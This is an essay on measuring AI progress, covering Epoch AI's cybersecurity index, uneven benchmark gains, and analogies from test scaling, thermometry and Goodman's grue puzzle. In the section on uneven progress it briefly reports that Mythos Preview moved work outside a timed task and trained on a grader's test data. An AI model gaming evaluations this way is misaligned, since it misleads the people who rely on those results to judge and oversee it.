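The clearest jump is in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a modified version of the ECI method to combine about fifteen benchmarks into a separate index. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, or turning a known weakness in a program into a working attack. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

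This index includes models from several companies, so Anthropic catching up can't explain the lead. The two intervals overlap, but both exclude zero. Epoch AI also had to decide what counts as a perfect score on some of the benchmarks. In ExploitGym, a model must use real weaknesses to run code of its choosing on the target, and the benchmark's creators estimate that this is possible for only 60 to 70% of the weaknesses. Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score and found that using any value from 50% upwards made little difference.

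When GPT-5.5 came out in April, some people argued that it was as good as Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, this was partly because some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on many of the tests available at the time. Two new benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, were hard enough for a large gap to appear.

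The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is much harder to interpret. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark that tests this skill on source code, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations disclosed. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In June it reached about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

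That is an enormous rise, but it reflects users' effort as well as the model's ability. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Suppose a model finds one serious flaw for every $2,000 of computing. If its users raise their spending from $200,000 to $700,000, the number of flaws found goes from 100 to 350 without any improvement in the model. To isolate the model's contribution, testers would have to give old and new models the same budget and the same code.

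The curl project comes closest to this, because its maintainers had reportedly already searched their widely used code library with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. But such heavily checked code may have had few serious flaws left for even a much better model to find. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities and the new model was probably better mainly at judging which ones were real and serious.

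### Uneven progress that no rescaling removes

If Mythos Preview's underlying ability had improved equally on every task, tests of similar difficulty should have shown roughly similar patterns. Anthropic's system card contains results on several research tasks for the same three models, in order of release.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making model-training code faster (average speed-up) | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
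| Training a four-legged robot (highest score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Forecasting time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

The trend in the first row depends on how one expresses the gain. In multiples of the original speed, the two steps are about the same size, at 17.5 and 17.9. As ratios, they shrink from 2.1 to 1.5. Neither measure shows an acceleration, but a scale that stretches high values enough could make the same three numbers look like they accelerate.

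In the last two rows, Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview did better than both. Changing the scale preserves the order of the scores, so it can't turn this into steady improvement or make it match the pattern in the first row. Chance could still explain a difference as small as the one between 5.71 and 5.80. Cheating can also distort such results. Mythos Preview found a way to move work outside the timed part of the first task, and in the forecasting task it trained on the grader's test data. Anthropic says it excluded runs with such problems.

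The gap between maths and coding is also real. Before Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 was 53 points behind GPT-5.4 on olympiad maths but only 4 behind on SWE-bench Pro. These differences are too large to be noise, and both of Opus 4.6's scores were in the middle of the range, where saturation isn't a problem. Anthropic's models had much more ground to make up in maths than in coding, so the size of the jump an index shows depends on how it weights the two. The gap between the early and April versions on the same cybersecurity tests also reflects a real difference between the models.

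### After Mythos Preview

In April, one could reasonably dismiss the bend in AECI as a single outlier. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up, or an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't repeat. Later results make chance less likely. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that progress on AECI was about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

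October 2025 is close to the release of Sonnet 4.5, the breakpoint that gave a ratio of 2.00 in April. Adding six more months of models changed that estimate little. The ratio of 4.28 now looks like an effect of the short window. The cause is harder to establish than the rate. In April, Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and attributed the identifiable gains to human work. In November, METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the continuing acceleration, but Anthropic had redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

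Epoch AI's table has no score for Mythos Preview. The nearest substitute is Claude Fable 5, which came out in June on the same day as Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. Fable 5 scored 162.5, about a point above the line through earlier record-setting models. Since Mythos 5 was generally at least as good as Mythos Preview, that score fits the outside estimate that Mythos Preview was near the industry trend.

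By November, the industry index had also moved above its old line. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. The line fitted to models up to March 2026 would have reached about 167, which puts Fable 5.2 roughly six months ahead. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as it adds data. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has 154.0 in the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.1 in the later table. But that revision of about one point is much smaller than the gap of about seven points between Fable 5.2 and the line. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 a few days later, so the departure no longer depends on one company's model, as it did in April.

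High index scores still don't translate evenly into useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

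Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments, had the sharpest rise of the year. Frontier models scored under 1% when ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, launched it in March. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Both are huge improvements, but starting scores so close to zero are little help in judging how much progress models had already made that the scores didn't show.

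The choice of setup matters more when comparing companies. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Plotting each company's best published result puts OpenAI 21 points ahead, but on the setup both models used, OpenAI is 9 points behind.

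## School tests and temperature: two older disputes about scales

Anyone who says that AI progress has sped up assumes that a step high on the scale represents as much progress as a step lower down. Education researchers and physicists had to ask whether the steps on their scales were equal long before AI researchers did. Physicists took most of a century to settle the question for temperature, and education researchers never settled it for school tests.

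### Do pupils grow apart as they get older?

A test for six-year-olds is useless for sixteen-year-olds, so researchers who want to follow children through school have to put tests for different ages on one scale. One way is to give every grade an extra test that contains questions from all the grades' tests. Epoch AI links easy and hard benchmarks in a similar way, but with far fewer test-takers.

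On a grade-equivalent scale, a pupil who scores 6 does as well as the median pupil in grade 6. On these scales, the spread of scores within a grade widens as pupils get older, which fits the popular belief that strong pupils keep pulling ahead. But when researchers built item response scales from the same or comparable tests, the spread often stayed constant or narrowed.

Schulz and Nicewander (1997), in *Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth*, a report for the testing organization ACT, showed that the same pupils can produce both patterns. They imagined pupils whose average achievement θ rises by a little less each year, while the standard deviation within each grade is always 1. Converted to grade equivalents, these pupils' scores closely follow the formula

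G = 0.57 + 0.5θ + 0.08θ²

An extra unit of θ therefore corresponds to about 0.5 + 0.16θ grades. That is 0.7 of a grade in grade 1, where the average θ is about 1.1, and two grades in grade 12, where the average is about 9.1. The spread in grade equivalents triples, although the spread in θ stays the same. The spread in the number of right answers on the all-grades test grows and then shrinks, because the test is too hard to separate the youngest pupils and too easy to separate the oldest.

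Schulz and Nicewander then did the same with height, using measurements of 160 boys. An age equivalent is the age at which a given height is typical.

| Age | Average height | Standard deviation in centimetres | Standard deviation in age equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.4 cm | 3.4 | 0.57 years |
| 10 | 139.8 cm | 5.8 | 1.1 years |
| 14 | 164.7 cm | 7.9 | 1.8 years |
| 16 | 175.1 cm | 6.7 | 3.6 years |
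| 18 | 178.1 cm | 6.5 | 3.9 years |

Between 14 and 18, the boys become more alike in centimetres, as late developers catch up, but less alike in years. A 14-year-old who is one standard deviation shorter than average is as tall as a typical 13-year-old, so he is one year behind. An 18-year-old who is one standard deviation shorter than average is as tall as a typical 15-year-old, so he is three years behind. The average boy has almost stopped growing by then, so each centimetre corresponds to more years.

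Age equivalents also don't show the growth spurt. The average boy gained 5.2 centimetres between ages 10 and 11 and 7.4 between 13 and 14, but in age equivalents the typical boy gains one year every year by definition. A scale defined by elapsed time can't show whether growth sped up. Epoch AI's index doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use release dates.

We can check that equal differences in centimetres are equal differences in height, because the same ruler fits between 100 and 110 centimetres and between 170 and 180. Nobody has a similar procedure for reading or maths, and Schulz and Nicewander conclude that growth trends in test scores are fundamentally arbitrary because the scores only rank pupils. Choosing an item response model doesn't avoid the problem. They cite an example by the psychometrician Frederic Lord in which a different scale fits the same answers equally well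 but changes the shape of growth. In 1994, Seltzer, Frank and Bryk concluded that the choice of scale can influence decisions about whether an educational programme works.

### Has anyone shown that ability is a quantity?

The psychologist Joel Michell argues in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008) that psychometrics, the science of mental testing, assumes that abilities are quantities without seriously testing the assumption. Levels of ability might have an order but not add up as levels of a quantity such as length do. No psychological theory explains what would make one question require exactly twice as much ability as another.

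The assumption does have consequences that researchers could check. Suppose a pupil's chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. Call the pupils' abilities A, B and C, and the difficulties of three questions d₁, d₂ and d₃. If the first pupil does at least as well on question 2 as the second does on question 1, then

A − d₂ ≥ B − d₁

If the second pupil does at least as well on question 3 as the third does on question 2, then

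B − d₃ ≥ C − d₂

Adding the two lines gives A − d₃ ≥ C − d₁, so the first pupil must do at least as well on question 3 as the third does on question 1. This condition, called double cancellation, doesn't follow from a ranking of pupils and questions alone, so real results could violate it. Michell knew of no research programme devoted to testing whether abilities are quantities.

Michell also points out that item response models get their spacing from pupils' inconsistency. If nobody ever slipped or guessed, each pupil would correctly answer every question up to some difficulty and none beyond it, and the results would give only an order. Oddly, better testing conditions would therefore make the measurement worse. This doesn't prove that abilities have no sizes, but equal steps in the simplest of these models are equal changes in the log-odds of a right answer, which may or may not be equal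 amounts of ability. METR's time horizon is less exposed to this problem because its spacing comes from human working times.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, had already answered an earlier version of the charge. They accept it for older methods that only add up right answers. They reply that item response models make predictions, and that psychometricians regularly reject models that fit badly. Testing a model's fit can't separate the assumption that ability is a quantity from the model's other assumptions, such as that the questions measure a single trait, but they argue that no science tests its hypotheses in isolation. They add that an ability can be a quantity and still fail double cancellation if some questions separate strong and weak pupils more sharply than others. Epoch AI gives each benchmark its own discrimination for this reason, so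 a failure of double cancellation there wouldn't prove that capability is not a quantity.

In a rejoinder, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell said that the charge was against psychometricians, not their models. The later paper gives a better answer: test-makers usually throw out questions that fit badly, so a good fit is partly a result of that selection. Even a fair test of fit can't distinguish between two scales that fit equally well, as in Lord's example. The capabilities index has the same problem with its link function. Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that evidence can refute these models, but we can learn very little about the spacing from it.

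### Choosing a thermometer without knowing the temperature

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists learned to measure temperature before they had a reliable theory of it. Even fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, were hard to establish. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) reports that the best thermometers of the 1770s differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in where they marked that point. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, then heated it to 112°C before it boiled. Scientists eventually got a more stable reference point by placing the thermometer in the steam at a standard pressure.

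Instrument makers marked 0 at the melting point of ice and 100 at the boiling point of water, then divided the distance between the marks into equal parts. The two fixed points don't determine the degrees between them. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, compares thermometers filled with three different liquids.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
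| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

If a room warms from 25 to 50 and then to 75 on a mercury thermometer, it has warmed by two equal steps. On an alcohol thermometer the steps are 22 and 26, and on a water thermometer they are 21 and 31, so warming that is steady on the mercury thermometer accelerates on the other two. To find out which liquid expands evenly, a scientist would have to compare each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be accurate.

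De Luc tried to avoid this circle by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, which should produce the temperature halfway between. On a scale with 80 degrees between the fixed points, the mixture should read 40. Mercury gave 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so De Luc preferred mercury. But the method works only if warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. The chemist John Dalton denied this, and nobody could test it without a trustworthy thermometer.

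In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked an easier question, whether thermometers of the same kind agree with one another. Mercury thermometers did not agree: when an air thermometer read 350°C, one made of ordinary glass read 354.0°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault had to assume only that an object has one temperature at a time, so the test did not depend on a disputed theory of heat. The test could also have failed to single out one kind of thermometer, because thermometers of every kind might have disagreed among themselves, or several kinds might have passed and contradicted one another.

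Regnault's test identifies a reliable instrument, but it can't show that the degrees represent equal differences in temperature. If the makers of air thermometers had replaced every number on the scale with its square, their instruments would still have agreed with one another.

### Equal degrees from a law of nature

In 1848, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* that the air scale was arbitrary because it still depended on one substance. He proposed a scale based on heat engines, which produce work as heat passes from a hot body to a cold one. Sadi Carnot had shown that the work a perfect engine gets from a unit of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance the engine contains. Thomson therefore defined the degrees so that a unit of heat passing to a body one degree colder produces the same work anywhere on the scale. This gave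 "equal steps" a definite meaning that did not depend on mercury, alcohol or air.

By 1854, Thomson had accepted James Joule's view that an engine turns some of its heat into work, and offered a new definition. On this scale, which is the basis of the modern kelvin, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

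An engine working across a very small interval dT converts a fraction dT/T of its heat into work. Steps that yield equal work are therefore equal steps in the logarithm of T, which makes the 1848 scale essentially the logarithm of the 1854 one. The figures in NYU's notes show how much this matters. The stretch from 100 to 200 on the air thermometer covers about 100 degrees on the 1854 scale but only 80 on the 1848 scale. (With modern values it would be 76.)

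Physicists thus had the same choice as someone comparing the capabilities index with the time horizon, where one scale is roughly the logarithm of the other. Their theory defined each scale exactly but did not make either the only correct one. Thomson called the later definition more convenient, and it also kept temperatures very close to those of the air thermometer.

A perfect engine doesn't exist, so Joule and Thomson used the theory to correct real gas thermometers. They forced gas through a narrow opening and measured how much it cooled, which showed how far it departed from an ideal gas. Later physicists refined the method. They initially treated air-thermometer readings as absolute temperatures, calculated the corrections, and used them to recalibrate the thermometer. The apparent circularity mattered little because the starting error was small. Joule and Thomson's corrections reached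 only about 0.4 degrees at 300°C. If the corrections had grown with each round, the physicists would have known something was wrong. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which researchers use an imperfect standard to build a better one and then use the better one to correct the first.

Agreement between different methods increased confidence in temperature measurements. In 1837, Claude Pouillet checked a thermocouple, which turns heat into an electric current, against an air thermometer, then used it to measure the freezing point of mercury as −40.5°C. Six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that value, according to NYU.

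The philosopher Bradford Skow sets a higher standard in *Does Temperature have a Metric Structure?* (2011). Skow argues that Kelvin's scale takes its ratios from quantities of heat, so it doesn't show that one temperature difference is really twice another. Skow thinks the only strong grounds for that claim came later, from statistical mechanics, which explains temperature through the behaviour of particles. Even if Skow is right, engineers could already use the 1854 scale to calculate how much work an engine would produce. An AI scale tied as reliably to something people care about would be a big improvement, whether or not it measured "real" amounts of intelligence.

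### Is AI measurement at the stage of early thermometers?

AI researchers have advantages over people who test children. They can run the same model thousands of times without tiring it, reset it between questions, and damage it to see which skills disappear. Loss also follows simple laws over an enormous range of compute. So it is reasonable to hope that today's indexes are like early thermometers, and that a later theory will justify a scale for them, as thermodynamics did for temperature.

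A serious reason to doubt the comparison with temperature is that benchmarks often rank two models in opposite orders, and no change of scale can fix that. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave steps of different sizes, but the hotter of two objects read higher on both. The shape of the graphs is a weaker reason for doubt. Early thermometers differed only by modest distortions, while AI progress is a straight line on one graph and an exponential on another. But Thomson's two temperature scales differed in the same way as those graphs, and physicists could convert either scale into the other.

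Scales of AI ability also have few fixed points that don't depend on AI. Epoch AI anchors its scale to two models. Like the melting and boiling points of water on a thermometer, these don't establish whether the steps between them are equal. The benchmarks also change along with the models. The time people take to do a task is a better anchor, but it varies a lot with who does the work.

Researchers could apply Regnault's test now by dividing the benchmarks at random into two sets, calculating an index from each, and checking whether both give the same gaps between the same models. The existing evidence is mixed. The capabilities index and the time horizon agree well given how different the tests are, but Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell sharply when METR left out a small share of the tasks.

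Passing that test would show only that the instrument is reliable. To give equal steps a meaning, researchers would also need a law like Carnot's, which connects capability to something they can measure separately and has the same form at every point on the scale. Training compute is one candidate, since a scale could count each tenfold increase as one step. But that scale would work only for models trained by the same methods, and its steps would measure the compute used to train a model rather than what the model can do.

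The most serious doubt is whether general capability is a single quantity. People could mostly agree by touch on what was hot or cold, but they disagree widely about how capable current AI is. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, a 2018 conference abstract, applies Chang's account to quality of life and finds that researchers can standardize the meaning of temperature but not that of quality of life. General capability is probably closer to quality of life in this respect. A narrower quantity, such as the length of software job that a model can finish, is much more likely to get a proper scale, because testers only have to agree on which jobs to include, whose working time to use and what counts as finishing.

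## Whether the plotted quantity decides what is being extrapolated

Changing a graph of AI progress removes some jumps but not others. The table lists the main cases and what the analysts changed in each.

| Case | First graph → second graph | What changed | What happened to the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's sums | Exact-match accuracy → token edit distance | Coarsening undone | It disappeared |
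| MMLU exam | Accuracy → Brier score | Substitution | The bend remained |
| MMLU exam | Picking a letter → completing the text | Substitution | It became a smoother rise |
| MMLU exam | Compute → training loss | Horizontal axis | The bend remained, at a loss of about 2.2 |
| Small networks adding long numbers | Most common result → share of successful runs | Averaging | It mostly disappeared, except between two and three layers |
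| Network learning addition modulo 113 | Test loss → restricted loss | Substitution | Improvement began thousands of passes earlier |
| METR's time horizon | Hours → doublings | Re-expression | The curve straightened, but the 2024 bend remained |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude models → all companies' models | Comparison set | It shrank to about two months of progress |
| Claude Mythos Preview | General index → cybersecurity index | Substitution | It grew to a lead of about seven months |

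The same type of metric change can affect trends differently. Replacing one metric with another smoothed one MMLU curve, left another bent, and made Mythos Preview look further ahead. Anyone who says that a jump was "just the metric" therefore has to show it for the two graphs being compared.

In some of these cases, the second graph shows something different from the first. The two general graphs that include Mythos Preview plot nearly the same scores, but Mythos Preview is the next Claude model on one and the next leading model from any company on the other. Both graphs can be accurate and still lead to different forecasts.

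### What puts the next model in the series

The general argument behind these cases has four steps.

1. To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster treats the next system as another member of a series. Someone who extends a line through GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 assumes that GPT-5 belongs with them.
2. Things belong to a series only in some respect. GPT-5 resembles the earlier models in being a language model from OpenAI, but it differs from them in its training, which taught it to reason at length before answering.
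3. The plotted quantity supplies one such respect. A graph of loss groups models by how well they predict text, and a graph of accuracy groups them by how many questions they answer correctly.
4. A different quantity can therefore put the same models in a different series, with a different expected continuation.

If this is right, the plotted quantity partly determines what the forecaster is extrapolating. This conclusion has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, the metric creates the category that the models belong to. There is no fact about whether the next model belongs with the earlier ones until someone chooses a metric, and two analysts who use different metrics are talking about different things. On the weak reading, the models already resemble and differ from one another in many ways, and the metric determines which of these patterns the evidence bears on.

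The four steps support only the weak reading. They show that the plotted quantity is one respect in which the models are alike, but not that it is the only one. The arithmetic results also favour the weak reading. Token edit distance showed that the small GPT-3 models were improving, and a larger test then confirmed this under exact match. If each metric had created its own kind of thing, results on one metric would have been no guide to results on the other.

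Still, the strong reading resembles a view that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman defended. He came to think that categories such as "planet" and "at rest" belong to particular descriptions of the world, and that no world is sorted into them until someone describes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman*, he held that "the Earth is at rest" and "the Earth moves" are both true, but of different worlds. He refused to resolve the apparent contradiction by adding "according to the geocentric system" to the first sentence, because that turns it into a statement about a system instead of about the Earth.

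But we can resolve the conflict without two worlds by saying what the Earth is moving relative to. Anyone can then convert a description that treats the Earth as fixed into one that treats the Sun as fixed, and hours and doublings convert in the same way. When no conversion is possible, as between scores in maths and in cybersecurity, the two numbers describe different properties of one model, so they don't conflict and don't require two worlds either.

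The plotted quantity only partly decides what is being extrapolated, because relabelling an axis leaves much unchanged. OpenAI trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 in much the same way, and that would be true even if nobody had ever tested their arithmetic. The network that learned addition modulo 113 adds by rotating around a circle, whichever loss a researcher plots. Relabelling also preserves the rank order of the models. Substituting a different metric can reverse that order, but it can't change how developers trained the models or how the models work.

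Some philosophers of science think about classification in general this way. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) describe Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds, in which scientific categories come from people's interests interacting with the way the world is. People choose what they want to find out, but the world determines which things are similar enough to help them do it.

### Goodman's puzzle about emeralds

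In the eighteenth century, David Hume pointed out that past cases never logically guarantee the next one. He argued that we make predictions anyway because repetition forms habits of expectation. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), which contains *The New Riddle of Induction*, Goodman replied that only some repetitions form such habits, and that the hard part is saying which ones.

If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have some reason to expect that other pieces will too. But learning that one man in a lecture room is a third son doesn't give us any reason to think the other men there are. Both inferences have the same form, going from one case to all cases, so their form can't explain why only the first is reasonable.

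Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how serious the problem is. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before the end of this year, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If these emeralds support the prediction that the next one will be green, they seem to support equally the prediction that the next one will be grue. But an emerald first examined next year is grue only if it is blue. The generalizations "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" agree about every emerald examined before the end of this year and disagree about the rest, though neither implies that any emerald changes colour.

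Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with, so we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions one. Goodman showed this with a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise". The definitions are symmetrical, so we can't tell from their form which word is suitable for prediction.

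Goodman called a generalization projectible if its past cases support predictions about new ones. It was already clear that "all emeralds are green" is projectible and "all emeralds are grue" is not, but Goodman wanted a rule for telling such generalizations apart. Without one, the advice to follow past regularities is useless because, as he wrote, "you can find them anywhere".

### Two regularities in the same small models

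The LaMDA results look like a real example. Every model up to about 27 billion parameters fitted two generalizations, "loss keeps falling as models grow" and "accuracy stays at chance". The first suggests that larger models will make progress on the task, and the second suggests that they won't. The second turned out to be false, but counting the cases in favour of each would not have shown which to follow, because the same models supported both.

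The parallel with Goodman's emeralds is incomplete. An emerald can't be both green and blue, so at most one of his predictions can come true. But loss can keep falling while accuracy stays at chance, as it did across the smaller LaMDA models. Predictions that both trends will continue conflict only if we assume a link between them, for example that accuracy starts to rise once the loss on a task drops below 1 nat. Researchers need separate evidence for such a link, which is why forecasts tested on new models are useful. Loss and accuracy are also different measurements, whereas "green" and "grue" describe the same observation.

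An emergent ability is somewhat like grue, because models lack it below a certain size and have it above. That alone is no reason to dismiss it. Water is solid below 0°C and liquid above, and we accept that boundary as natural because we know from many samples where it lies and have a theory of why it is there. For most emergent abilities, researchers have neither that evidence nor a theory.

Expressing the same measurements in different units gives a closer parallel to Goodman's puzzle, because it can lead to predictions that can't both be right. METR put the 50% time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 at 293 and 719 minutes, and Anthropic released the two models ten weeks apart. Two forecasters might each expect another equal step ten weeks later. One measures the step in minutes, adds 426 and predicts 1,145 minutes. The other measures it in doublings, multiplies by the same factor as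 last time and predicts 1,764 minutes.

In general, let y₁ and y₂ be the scores of two models and f the scale on which a forecaster draws a straight line. For a third model after an equal interval, the forecast is

y₃ = f⁻¹(2f(y₂) − f(y₁))

Extending a straight line through two evenly spaced scores, y₁ and y₂, by one more interval gives 2y₂ − y₁ if the forecaster plots the score itself and y₂²/y₁ if the forecaster plots its logarithm. If the third model could handle 1,400 minutes of work, and METR had enough long tasks to measure that, the model would be ahead of the trend in minutes and behind the trend in doublings.

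Each forecaster will think that the other expects a change of pace. Measured in minutes, progress speeds up under the second forecast, from a gain of 426 to a gain of 1,045. Measured in doublings, progress slows down under the first forecast, from 1.3 to 0.7. Similarly, speakers of each colour language think that speakers of the other expect emeralds found after t to differ from those found before.

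The forecasts differ because each person preferred the straight line on their own graph. Relabelling the axis didn't cause the disagreement by itself, since the second forecaster could draw the prediction of 1,764 minutes on either graph, as a straight line on one and a rising curve on the other. So the choice of scale affects the forecast through a preference for simple shapes, and that preference needs a justification.

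### Why we expect green

Goodman's own solution depends on how people have used words in the past. A word is entrenched if people have often used it, or another word for the same things, in generalizations that they extended to new cases. "Green" is much better entrenched than "grue", which has no such history. When two generalizations fit the evidence equally well but conflict, Goodman chooses the one with the better entrenched word. If neither word is better entrenched, his rules don't support either prediction.

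If the two Opus models were the only data, entrenchment would favour minutes, since people have planned work in minutes and hours for much longer than in doublings. METR's longer record rules out that choice, because growth has clearly not been steady in minutes since 2019. But the record doesn't settle whether the doubling time is constant or getting shorter, and neither idea has a much longer history than the other. Entrenchment therefore helps least with the question forecasters disagree about most. It also gives old metrics an advantage they may not deserve, but it does explain why people distrust a metric that someone invented after seeing the results.

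Goodman suggested, in a passage quoted in *Natural Kinds and Projectible Predicates*, that entrenchment might also help us tell genuine kinds from artificial ones. W. V. Quine reversed the explanation in the 1969 essay *Natural Kinds*, arguing that we can generalize about green things but not grue things because only green things form a kind. People are born with a sense of which things are similar, and it works fairly well because natural selection favoured creatures that formed correct expectations. Science later corrects that sense, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish.

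Quine's argument gives us good reason to trust our sense of colour but little reason to trust our sense of AI progress, because natural selection never shaped our ability to judge how far apart two language models are. People have had only a few years of experience to correct their impressions of whether a new release is a huge leap or a disappointment.

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, gives a more detailed account of what makes a kind useful for prediction. He starts from a difficulty in the work of John Locke, who called the sorting of things into kinds the workmanship of the understanding. Suppose "gold" meant any shiny yellow solid. Some samples would resist nitric acid because of their inner structure, but we would have no reason to expect the next one to resist it, because it might be brass. Generalizations about gold work only if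 the things we call gold share the structure that explains their behaviour. Boyd concludes that causes in the world determine the right definition of a useful kind, so people have to discover it instead of settling it by agreement.

Models that score 25% on MMLU can differ greatly in what they know. Some know almost nothing, while others know many of the answers but can't yet pick the matching letter, as was true of OLMo-7B for part of its training. More training, or a little practice with exam questions, will affect these models very differently, so their shared score is a bad basis for predicting their later scores.

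Training loss was a better basis for extrapolation in the experiment by Du and colleagues, because their models had all learned from the same mixture of text. It can be a poor basis when the training data differ. So by Boyd's standard, a quantity's projectibility depends on whether the models that share a value of it also share the relevant causes. Outsiders would find this hard to check for the leading commercial models, because companies keep much of their training secret.

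Boyd was replying to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who doubted that categories of people could be natural kinds. People learn how others classify them and change their behaviour in response, so the classification changes the people it describes. Benchmarks have a similar effect because developers watch the scores and train for them, which is probably why newer models had such an advantage on letter questions. A popular metric can therefore change the next model as well as the forecast. This ordinary causal influence doesn't support the strong reading, but it gives forecasters a reason to expect that a trend on a famous benchmark will differ from one on an obscure benchmark.

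A simpler answer to Goodman is to keep whichever generalizations go on succeeding. Before t, "green" and "grue" have the same record on emeralds. However, any earlier date could have served as t, and each earlier version of "grue" failed once its date passed, which is a sensible reason to distrust the current version.

Goodman's good reply is that this treats all the versions of "grue" as alike, and we need a reason for grouping them. He makes the same point about metals. Learning that all iron conducts electricity makes it more credible that all zirconium does, but not that everything on his desk does. To explain the difference, we already have to know that materials are a good way to group things and desks are not.

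Past success therefore can't logically be the foundation of all prediction. But forecasters only need to choose between methods, and in AI they can repeatedly check forecasts against new measurements. The next good measurement will show that at least one of the forecasts of 1,145 and 1,764 minutes is wrong. After a dozen such tests, one method may have a clearly better record, provided that people can agree on which forecasts came closest.

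### Which forecast was closer?

Which of two forecasts was closer can depend on the scale. Suppose a model's true time horizon is 100 minutes, and two forecasters predicted 60 and 150. The first was closer in minutes, with an error of 40 against 50, but the second was closer in doublings, with an error of 0.58 against 0.74.

Miller (1975), in *The accuracy of predictions*, found a more general version of this problem, which arises when theories predict two or more quantities. In an example from Fitelson (2011), *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, φ and ψ could be the velocities of two objects. The last two columns contain new quantities calculated from φ and ψ.

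| | φ | ψ | α = ψ − 2φ | β = 2ψ − 3φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |
| Theory 2 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |
| Truth | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

Theory 2 is closer to the truth on both φ and ψ, but Theory 1 is closer on both α and β. No information is lost in switching from one pair to the other, because φ = β − 2α and ψ = 2β − 3α. The formulas that give α and β in terms of φ and ψ are the same with the two pairs exchanged, so the symmetry is as complete as it was for "green" and "grue".

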